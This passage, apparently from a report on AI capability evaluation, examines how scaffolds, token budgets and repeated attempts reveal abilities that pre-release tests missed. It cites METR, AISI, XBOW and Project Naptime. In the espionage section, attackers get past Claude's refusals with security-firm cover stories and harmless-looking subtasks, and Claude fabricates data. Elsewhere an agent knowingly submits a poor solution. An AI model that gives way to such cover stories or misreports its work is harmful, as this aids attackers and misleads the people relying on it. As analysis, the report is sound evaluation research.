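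METR said the 26 points may be too high, because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It said its estimates may also be too low, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and left many obvious techniques untried.

Most of METR's later tests use the scaffolds ReAct or Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model advise, propose actions and rate them. In February 2026, METR published a comparison of these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have built around their own models, although *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test those products. The comparison measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. METR then resampled its results many times to see how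 often each scaffold gave the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The transcripts suggest why the products did no better. METR's tasks run without a human, but GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work if the user wanted it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR also suspected that Claude Code needed a larger token budget, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the preliminary result.

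A much larger effect appears in Starace (2026), *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was a ReAct loop. In another, the same model took turns as a planner, an actor and a rater who could send the work back. In the last, the model wrote a plan without using any tools, and a fresh copy carried it out. These are the results on the harder of the two levels tested:

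| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The gap for Opus 4.7 is 28 points, the largest in the study. A tester who used only the ReAct loop would have thought Opus could answer little more than half of these questions.

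In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) found much less variation in success. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two scaffolds, OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference came close to statistical significance.

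The scaffolds differed far more in token use. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose did. Some of this gap may come from differences in how tokens were counted, which Vats and Golev mention as one likely cause. With Qwen, Goose's figures work out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, against about 26,000 for OpenCode, and 750 is surprisingly few for a scaffold that has to send the model its instructions and history at every turn. If even part of the gap is real, a tester with a fixed budget could run many more attempts in one scaffold than in another.

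### Why the answers differ

The reported gain from a scaffold depends a good deal on the quality of the baseline scaffold it is compared with. METR's basic agent was simple but worked well. METR also tried two popular alternatives, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the software library LangChain, with the same model, and both did noticeably worse. A study that had started from AutoGPT would have reported a larger gain from the same final scaffold.

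Zhang and colleagues collect many cases of this kind. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR, however, found no advantage for Claude Code over ReAct with the same model. On a smaller software benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold designed for software repair and 34% in a general-purpose one, and o4-mini's score fell by nearly 48 points with the same change. These gaps mostly show how much capability a badly suited scaffold can hide. More features don't always help. In one company's tests, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

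How much a scaffold helps also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with the same computing set-up and time limit. When one of the models, Gemma 4, had to find facts in patient histories too long for its context window, it answered 49% of the questions in a scaffold called ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex. A scaffold can make searching through files much easier or harder. On complicated data workflows, such as finding every suitable clinical trial for a patient, the same model scored about 1% in both scaffolds, presumably because the work was too hard for it. Across all the models, the choice of scaffold, including how well it suited a particular model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results.

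For coding in a terminal, the basic loop already seems to supply most of what the model needs. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, mini-swe-agent reaches about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Scaffolds with similar averages can still differ on particular jobs. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenHands succeeded in 69% of attempts to write new programs and the other two scaffolds in 38%, though the comparison covers only eight tasks.

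Developers' training also affects how much a scaffold can add. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested open models that other groups had fine-tuned on recordings of agents at work. One was trained on recordings from the OpenHands scaffold. Fine-tuning raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved from 25.2% to 49.7% in OpenHands, but only from 14.0% to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent. Another model's score fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode could not read. An evaluator who saw only the 8.4% would badly underestimate that model, and a customer could recover most of the lost score with a small program that translates the commands.

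Finally, some differences between scaffolds come from errors in the runs. Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how good the answers were. Time limits can also explain part of the difference. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a set of scientific problems, changing the scaffold around one model raised its score by 11.0 points, or by 8.6 points when the researchers excluded runs that timed out.

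Errors affected the GAIA study more seriously. Anthropic's service returned an unexpected code that ended 314 runs. All of these were in the two planning scaffolds, and about three-quarters were on the harder level. The GAIA table leaves those runs out. Counting them as failures shrinks the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. The error occurred when the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context window, which happens in long runs, so the lost runs may well have involved harder questions than average. The true gap is probably between the two figures.

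The ReAct loop and the planning scaffolds in that study also had different tools. The ReAct loop came from an existing package and gave the model a web browser to operate, while the planning scaffolds provided a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points therefore combine the effect of planning with the effect of better tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them were within about 1 point of each other. Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode to limit costs. A model that can't reason at length before acting probably gains more from a scaffold that makes it write a plan, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use, with reasoning on.

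### Do stronger models gain less?

Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. Among Anthropic's models, this held only on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

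Starace offers two explanations and cannot choose between them. A poor scaffold may hold back a stronger model more than a weaker one when the task is hard enough to need the extra ability. Or the strong models may have had little room to improve on the easy questions, where Opus already scored above 80% in every scaffold.

The result looks different if we compare only the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools. The gaps between them on the harder questions are 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is much closer to the original prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit this pattern, because it is stronger than Haiku and Sonnet on these questions but has a gap of 11 points. So the study doesn't show that stronger models are more sensitive to the structure of the loop, but testers still can't assume that they are insensitive to it.

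Evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds help weaker or stronger models more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o's results on software repairs ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The Claude range combines two models, and the figures come from different sources. In *AutoLab* (2026), which tests agents on long research and engineering tasks, Kimi K2.6's mean score rose from 0.21 to 0.64 with a different scaffold and a custom prompt. Models that were weaker at solving a problem in one pass gained the most, because they could find by trial and error what a stronger model worked out immediately. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, observed that larger models often benefited more from enhancements, since small ones struggled to learn to use tools.

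These findings may be compatible. A model needs some minimum ability before it can use a tool or learn from an error message, and beyond that point a loop helps most with tasks that it can't yet do in one pass. As models improve, they stop needing the scaffold for easy tasks and start to benefit from it on harder ones. If that is right, a small scaffold effect on familiar tasks doesn't mean the effect will be small on the hardest tasks the model can attempt, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

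### Do released models hold a large unused reserve?

Researchers disagree about how much more today's models could do if people used them better, and some think it is a lot. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2023 that a model like GPT-4 might later become significantly more capable in some areas with only minor changes. GPT-3's arithmetic is a good precedent, since two years passed before researchers measured how much it improved when the model wrote out its steps. If someone can't think of a better technique today, that is weak evidence about what thousands of people will find in three years. Developers also tend to move on to the next model instead of studying the last one, so much of the search for better techniques may never happen.

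Zhang and colleagues cite a more recent case in which an automated search rewrote the scaffold around GPT-5.4 and raised its score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. They argue that when models of similar strength attempt long tasks, the choice of scaffold often affects the score more than the choice of model.

The other side thinks developers have already taken most of the easy gains. Developers now train models on many agent tasks, so a released model needs less help from a clever scaffold. METR concluded from its 2024 experiment that it is probably not easy to raise an agent's ability dramatically once a developer has trained the model competently for such work. The good results of mini-swe-agent also fit this view. *Harness Engineering* hypothesizes that each addition to a scaffold brings less than the one before.

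*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. The researchers ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a common scaffold and in its own developer's product. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. They conclude that a scaffold can affect performance but "does not substitute for base-model capability".

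This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues because the two groups compared different sets of models. Shi and colleagues included everything from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so the models differed a lot. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to models of similar strength. In their main example, six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another in the same scaffold, so a 9.5-point change from switching scaffolds looks large by comparison. Neither ratio helps much in predicting what a particular released model might do next year, and the size of the scaffold effect in points is more useful.

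A comparison of existing scaffolds measures the gap between the worst and the best of them, whereas the reserve is the gap between the best scaffold tested and the best that anyone could build. The 48 points that o4-mini lost in an unsuitable scaffold are therefore weak evidence of the reserve's size. The 7 points that the automated search gained for GPT-5.4 are better evidence, because the search started from a reasonable baseline. METR's failed attempts to gain much from extra effort are also better evidence.

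The case for a modest reserve looks much stronger for software tasks than for work that developers have not trained their models to do. Developers train heavily on software tasks, many people work on the scaffolds, and careful comparisons mostly find differences of less than 10 points between competent scaffolds. In discussing its own result, METR noted that dangerous tasks might be further from what OpenAI had optimized for and so leave more room for easy improvements. It wrote that it expected "substantial headroom to remain", even though it had found little itself.

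These studies also leave out some ways a customer could extend a model. They limit how long the agent may work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested larger token budgets in a single simple scaffold and presents its results as a conservative lower bound. The studies also mostly offer standard tools, such as a command line, a browser and a file editor. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 project in which Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot. Given a short instruction to make a chemical such as ibuprofen, the system could search the web for a method, write the robot's code and interpret the results. A comparison of coding scaffolds would not have revealed that ability.

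## What do longer runs reveal that short tests hide?

A customer can also get more out of a released model by letting it work longer, without rewriting its scaffold. Suppose the coding assistant has a limit of 1 million tokens per repair and reaches it while still looking for the fault. Raising the limit to 10 million may take one line in a settings file. Researchers call the computation a model uses on a task test-time compute or inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training, and usually measure it in tokens.

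### One long attempt or many short ones

A user with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or split them across ten separate attempts of 1 million each. In a long attempt, the agent has time to work through many steps and fix its own mistakes. Separate attempts help because a model chooses its words partly at random, so each attempt may take a different approach, and only one has to succeed.

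If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A tester who ran only five attempts would see no successes about 90% of the time.

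The 87% is only useful if somebody can recognize the successful attempt. This is easy when the model is fixing a program, because the user can run the program's tests on every proposed fix. But if the model writes 100 medical opinions and two are right, the user still has to work out which two.

The formula also requires the chance of success on the particular task, which a benchmark average doesn't provide. A model could score 2% because it has a 2% chance on every task, or because it always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the rest. In the second case, it would still solve only 2% of the tasks after a hundred attempts at each.

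The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured how the two ways of spending tokens compare. Its study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* took a fixed budget for each task and either gave it all to one attempt or split it among ten. The results are averages over six models, and a task counts as solved if any attempt solved it:

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
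|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

A question from Humanity's Last Exam takes few steps, so splitting the token budget across several attempts helps from a total of only about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro it helps only above about 23 million, presumably because an agent that runs out of tokens before it has understood the code gains nothing from nine more attempts of the same length. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one.

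A scaffold can also combine the two. RE-Bench is METR's set of machine learning research tasks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post on the blog joelbkr, METR researchers recall expecting the agents' results to level off quickly. A single attempt typically did, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew. RE-Bench tasks typically let the agent see its score as it works, so a simple program could run the attempts one after another and keep the best. A plateau in one long run may therefore come from how the run uses its tokens, and a user who uses them differently may get past it.

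### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, which also evaluates models' security abilities, published results from their private security tests, run with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. When the context window filled up, AISI's scaffold condensed older material so the agent could keep working, and Irregular did something similar. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

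AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but used 25 times as many extra tokens.

AISI then looked at other kinds of work. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one simple agent loop. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. These are the average gains from raising the budget above the level that published tests commonly use:

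| Benchmark | Common budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows almost no gain for software tasks because it starts from the top of the common range of budgets. Published tests on TerminalBench limit time instead of tokens, and AISI estimates that these limits are equivalent to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. A tester at the lower end would miss most of the gain. Readers of a published score usually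 can't tell where in the range its token budget falls, since 42 of the 61 sources that AISI checked gave no token limit.

Token budgets matter most on very long tasks. One of AISI's tests is a simulated company network in which the agent has to complete 32 linked steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's first paper on the test, estimated that this would take a human expert 14 hours, but AISI now puts it at about 20. No model completed all the steps with a budget below 30 million tokens. The paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau, and AISI notes that the person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to do this.

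AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later model, a version of Claude Mythos Preview, completed the whole network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in this test. If it had stopped every run at 10 million, even this model would not have completed the network once.

AISI also used its shorter security tasks to estimate how the token budget affects a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

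The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In AISI's earlier account of these tasks, the longest was 12 hours, only six lasted eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on those six. AISI also wrote that without a tight token cap, the best models succeed too often for their horizon to be calculated. The estimate for 50 million tokens therefore seems to extrapolate beyond the tasks. Concluding that the horizon grows several-fold is safer than relying on the exact figure. AISI still tracks progress at 2.5 million tokens because a constant budget makes models from different years comparable, but it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

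### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer also tend to take AI agents more tokens, though with a good deal of scatter. AISI found this by comparing the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks. Very roughly, AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

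Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens for every hour a task would take a person, and a test has four tasks that would take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, the agent completes the first two and runs out of tokens on the others. A cap of 5 million adds the 4-hour task, and a cap of 10 million adds the 8-hour one. The agent's skill is the same throughout, but a tester using the lowest cap would conclude that it can't do 4-hour tasks. Each doubling of the cap adds one task, which may be why AISI's success rates rose by similar amounts with every doubling.

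Testers score a run that hits the token cap as a failure, just like a run that produces a wrong answer. To judge whether the cap is causing failures, they can check how far into the budget the successful runs finished. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the original budgets were 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR recalculated each agent's score at every smaller budget, counting runs that were unfinished at that point as failures. If the score levels off well before the cap, the budget was probably large enough. A sudden rise at the end suggests that the agent rushed to submit its work as its tokens ran out.

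An agent may also stop before it reaches any cap. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model by training it further. According to the joelbkr post, several leading agents stopped after about two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to produce better results. Raising the cap would not help these agents unless the scaffold prompted them to continue.

### Why newer models gain more

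A larger budget helps only if the agent can avoid unrecoverable mistakes long enough to use it. Suppose an older agent has a 1% chance of making such a mistake at each step. It gets through a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time, so a budget large enough for 500 steps adds almost nothing. If a newer agent's chance of such a mistake is 0.1% per step, it gets through 100 steps 90% of the time and 500 steps 61% of the time. A test that stops every run after 100 steps would show that the newer agent is better, but not that it can usually complete a 500-step task.

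According to AISI, until recently many agents lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks, so they mostly wasted extra tokens. AISI and Irregular found that models from around November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* separates the improvement between model generations into three parts. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in the analysis, which counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in at least two attempts. On five of the six, they also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. Token savings appeared on only four. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the task set.

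AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper when models are tested with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer who tests this year's model with last year's token budget will therefore probably underestimate it by more than they underestimated last year's model.

### Tasks where extra tokens add little

HealthBench is the clearest exception. All six models' scores levelled off within the 16,000 tokens commonly allowed for it, and allowing hundreds of times more tokens added only 0.3 points. Letting the models submit several answers raised the success rate by about 14 points, but only because the researchers counted the best answer. The models often gave a good answer and later replaced it with a worse one. The extra attempts would therefore help a doctor who could pick out the best answer, but might leave a patient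 who read only the last one worse off.

AISI concludes that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The feedback experiment on Humanity's Last Exam supports this. Further submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold told the model whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Users who don't already know the answer can't give the model that feedback, so the smaller gain is a better guide to ordinary use on such questions. For software, the user's own tests can often provide it.

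A higher spending limit can also help much more on one task than on another in the same field. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open model, on attack and defense tasks in computer security. On hacking puzzles, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. On investigations of past attacks, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They attribute the difference to the investigator's need to choose the right searches, which a larger budget does not help the model do.

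Results on software are mixed. AISI mentions METR results suggesting that performance on some software tasks may not keep improving at high budgets, and METR's rerun of Claude Code with a larger budget also suggests this. On SWE-Bench Pro, most unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, even though it had tokens left.

Several of the positive results rest on small samples. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems, and the gain of 11.7 points has a margin of error of about 11. The simulated network is a single scenario. AISI says it ran its security tasks enough times to show that budgets matter, but not enough to estimate success rates precisely.

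### How an expensive run becomes routine

A single long run is not very expensive, but testers pay for many of them. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's security runs each cost less than $60, and about $10 on average. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

A user who cares about only one of those tasks could spend the same $3,550 on 355 attempts at it. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the tester's five attempts have about a 5% chance of producing at least one success, and the user's 355 have about a 97% chance.

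The user may also consider the money well spent. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and has a 1% chance of succeeding, a success costs $1,000 on average. That is a poor price for a quick repair but a reasonable one for work that would take an engineer a month. The joelbkr post gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. Each problem would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labor, while agents in the test spend at most a few dollars per run.

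The cost of reaching a given score then falls after release. METR (2026) describes an agent by the score it reaches at each level of spending, which also shows how much it must spend to reach a particular score. Epoch AI, a research group, has tracked the lowest cost of reaching a particular score with available models on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost falls by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

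Their most striking example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini reached it in January 2025 for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents. The price of reaching a score falls fastest when the score is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also depends on the benchmark and the method. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) had very roughly estimated the rate at 5- to 10-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold.

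Most of this fall comes from newer models, which reach the same score with cheaper tokens or fewer of them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of models sold through programming interfaces from January 2025 to July 2026. Models that stayed on sale became only about 7% cheaper per token each year. After adjusting for the rising ability of the models on offer, Zhu estimates a fall of about 40% a year. This is far slower than 13-fold, partly because Zhu measures posted token prices across the whole market, whereas Epoch AI follows the cheapest way to reach each score. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, though the data were limited. Epoch AI's benchmarks don't include long agent tasks either, so a 50-million-token run may not become 13 times cheaper every year.

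A customer who stays with the same hosted model will therefore pay almost as much for a long run next year as now. New results from that model will come mainly from people spending more on it than the testers did. Open models are a partial exception, because their users can benefit directly from cheaper hardware and more efficient software. But a developer that accepts a dangerous ability because using it costs thousands of dollars may not be able to rely on that cost for long, since a newer model from another company could offer the same ability for much less.

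## What have people found released models doing that tests had not shown?

Discoveries after release are harder to interpret than controlled experiments, in which researchers change only the prompt, the scaffold or the budget. When someone announces that a released model has done something remarkable, it takes some work to find out whether tests before release had missed it.

### Three questions for each case

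Most cases in which a released model did something that tests had not shown fall into three groups. To sort them, it helps to know whether the weights were the same in the test and in the later success, whether anybody had tested the ability before release (and what the system card reported), and what people added afterwards. A test missed an ability if testers tried to measure it and recorded a low score, but somebody later succeeded with the same weights, as happened with GPT-3's arithmetic and step-by-step prompting. An ability was never tested if no published test covered it. It was already known if a careful reader of the published results would have expected it. Only the first group shows that a test was misleading about an ability it was meant to measure.

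A product's name doesn't necessarily identify a single set of weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a set of models behind a router, a program that chooses a model for each request. OpenAI keeps training the router on how people use the product. The card also says that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

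The GPT-5 card contains a small example of a missed ability. In July 2025, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer, on an exercise in a simulated network, and it failed all 16 attempts. For the GPT-5 card a month later, OpenAI ran the same exercise 30 times and ChatGPT agent succeeded once, which OpenAI attributes to the larger number of attempts. If the true success rate is 1 in 30, the chance of 16 straight failures is (29/30)¹⁶, or about 58%, so the July test was more likely to miss the ability than to find it. A small update to the model could also explain a single success, and an agent that works once in 30 attempts is not much use to most people.

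### Re-running a security benchmark with tools

A much larger gap appeared in 2024. Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Models did badly, and Meta concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defense. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because the model was given a whole program and had to produce one answer, with no reasoning allowed. A human researcher would run the program, look at the result and try again.

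Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It checked each solution automatically. The model had up to 16 steps per attempt and up to 20 separate attempts. These are the scores on one group of tests, where 1.00 is perfect:

| Model | Original test, 1 attempt | Original test, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
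|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta had reported 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, and Glazunov and Brand got 0.02 when they repeated the original test, so a silent update to the model is very unlikely to explain the later gain. In the table, repeated attempts alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.20, and all of those successes were partial solutions. A single attempt with tools and room to reason raised it to 0.71.

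GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained little at first, with a prompt that did not mention that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find one, its score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. A tester who used the tools with the original prompt would have missed most of what Flash could do.

This case meets the strict standard, though the low scores came from a public benchmark of models already on sale, not from a developer's own test before release. Meta's practical conclusion held up better than its scores. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models would have to improve substantially before they could affect security researchers' daily work, because much of that work is finding the right place to look in a large system. Every program in the benchmark was small and certain to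 contain a flaw.

### GPT-5 and XBOW

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Its system card reported that GPT-5's main reasoning model did about as well on hacking puzzles as an older model, o3. The GPT-5 model could not complete any of five exercises in simulated networks without hints.

Eight days later, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported very different results. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, which means attacking a customer's systems to find and report their weaknesses. When XBOW replaced the combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models in its agent with GPT-5, the agent's success rate on the company's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. On live systems, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The median number of steps it needed to build a working attack fell from 24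 to 17.

The post presents this as a hidden ability that OpenAI's tests had not brought out. XBOW has a commercial interest in that reading, since it implies that a model is worth much more inside XBOW's product. Its figures compare GPT-5 with other models in the same platform, so they don't directly measure how much the platform adds to GPT-5. To measure that, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same targets with and without the platform.

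Some indirect evidence suggests that the platform mattered. De Moor and Ziegler write that they had little success with o3, while GPT-5 was the best model they had tried. If o3 and GPT-5 perform about equally in OpenAI's scaffold but very differently in XBOW's, then testing in OpenAI's scaffold missed a real difference. They suggest that the difference is partly due to GPT-5's skill at writing long and correct sequences of commands, which a test with short solutions would hardly show. OpenAI similarly found that its smaller model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, did better than the main one on the network exercises, probably because it worked for longer on each attempt.

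Still, some of the difference between GPT-5 and o3 showed up before release. The system card includes tests by an outside company, Pattern Labs, in which GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed. GPT-5 completed 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI also wrote that its own results were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolds could raise them substantially. De Moor and Ziegler quote this warning and say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment. It seems fairest to say that OpenAI's own tests missed the improvement, and that XBOW later found it mattered more in practice than the card suggested.

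XBOW could make its comparison only after GPT-5 was released. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had early access and tested the model in its own agents for a couple of weeks (XBOW, 2026). It would have found a similar jump before release, so whether a capability is discovered before or after release depends partly on who gets access and when.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described attackers who had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and says the group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them.

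The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that split an operation into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

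Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of request. According to Anthropic, the operators got around that by claiming to work for security firms testing defenses, and each small job looked legitimate on its own. Because the cover story affected Claude's willingness to help rather than its abilities, a test of capability would not have revealed this weakness, although a test of Claude's refusals might have.

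The strict standard is hard to apply because Anthropic does not name the version of Claude. The separate skills were already known, since Anthropic's system cards of that period reported results on security exercises, and the company had described an attacker who used Claude in break-ins earlier in 2025, with a human directing each step. But no published test had covered a campaign against many targets at once, with a framework that kept records for days and human supervisors who stepped in at a few points.

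Ars Technica, a technology news site, reported that month that outside security researchers questioned the 90% figure and doubted how autonomous the campaign was. One of them, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everybody else does. These doubts are difficult to settle because Anthropic's document names no victims and gives no technical traces that other defenders could look for. A share of "tactical work" is also hard to interpret, because an ordinary scanning program carries out nearly all the actions in a scan without having planned the attack.

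The document also gives reasons not to read too much into the campaign. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. The campaign's existence seems well supported, because Anthropic could see the accounts and had little to gain from inventing misuse of its own product. Exactly how autonomously Claude acted is much less certain.

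### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

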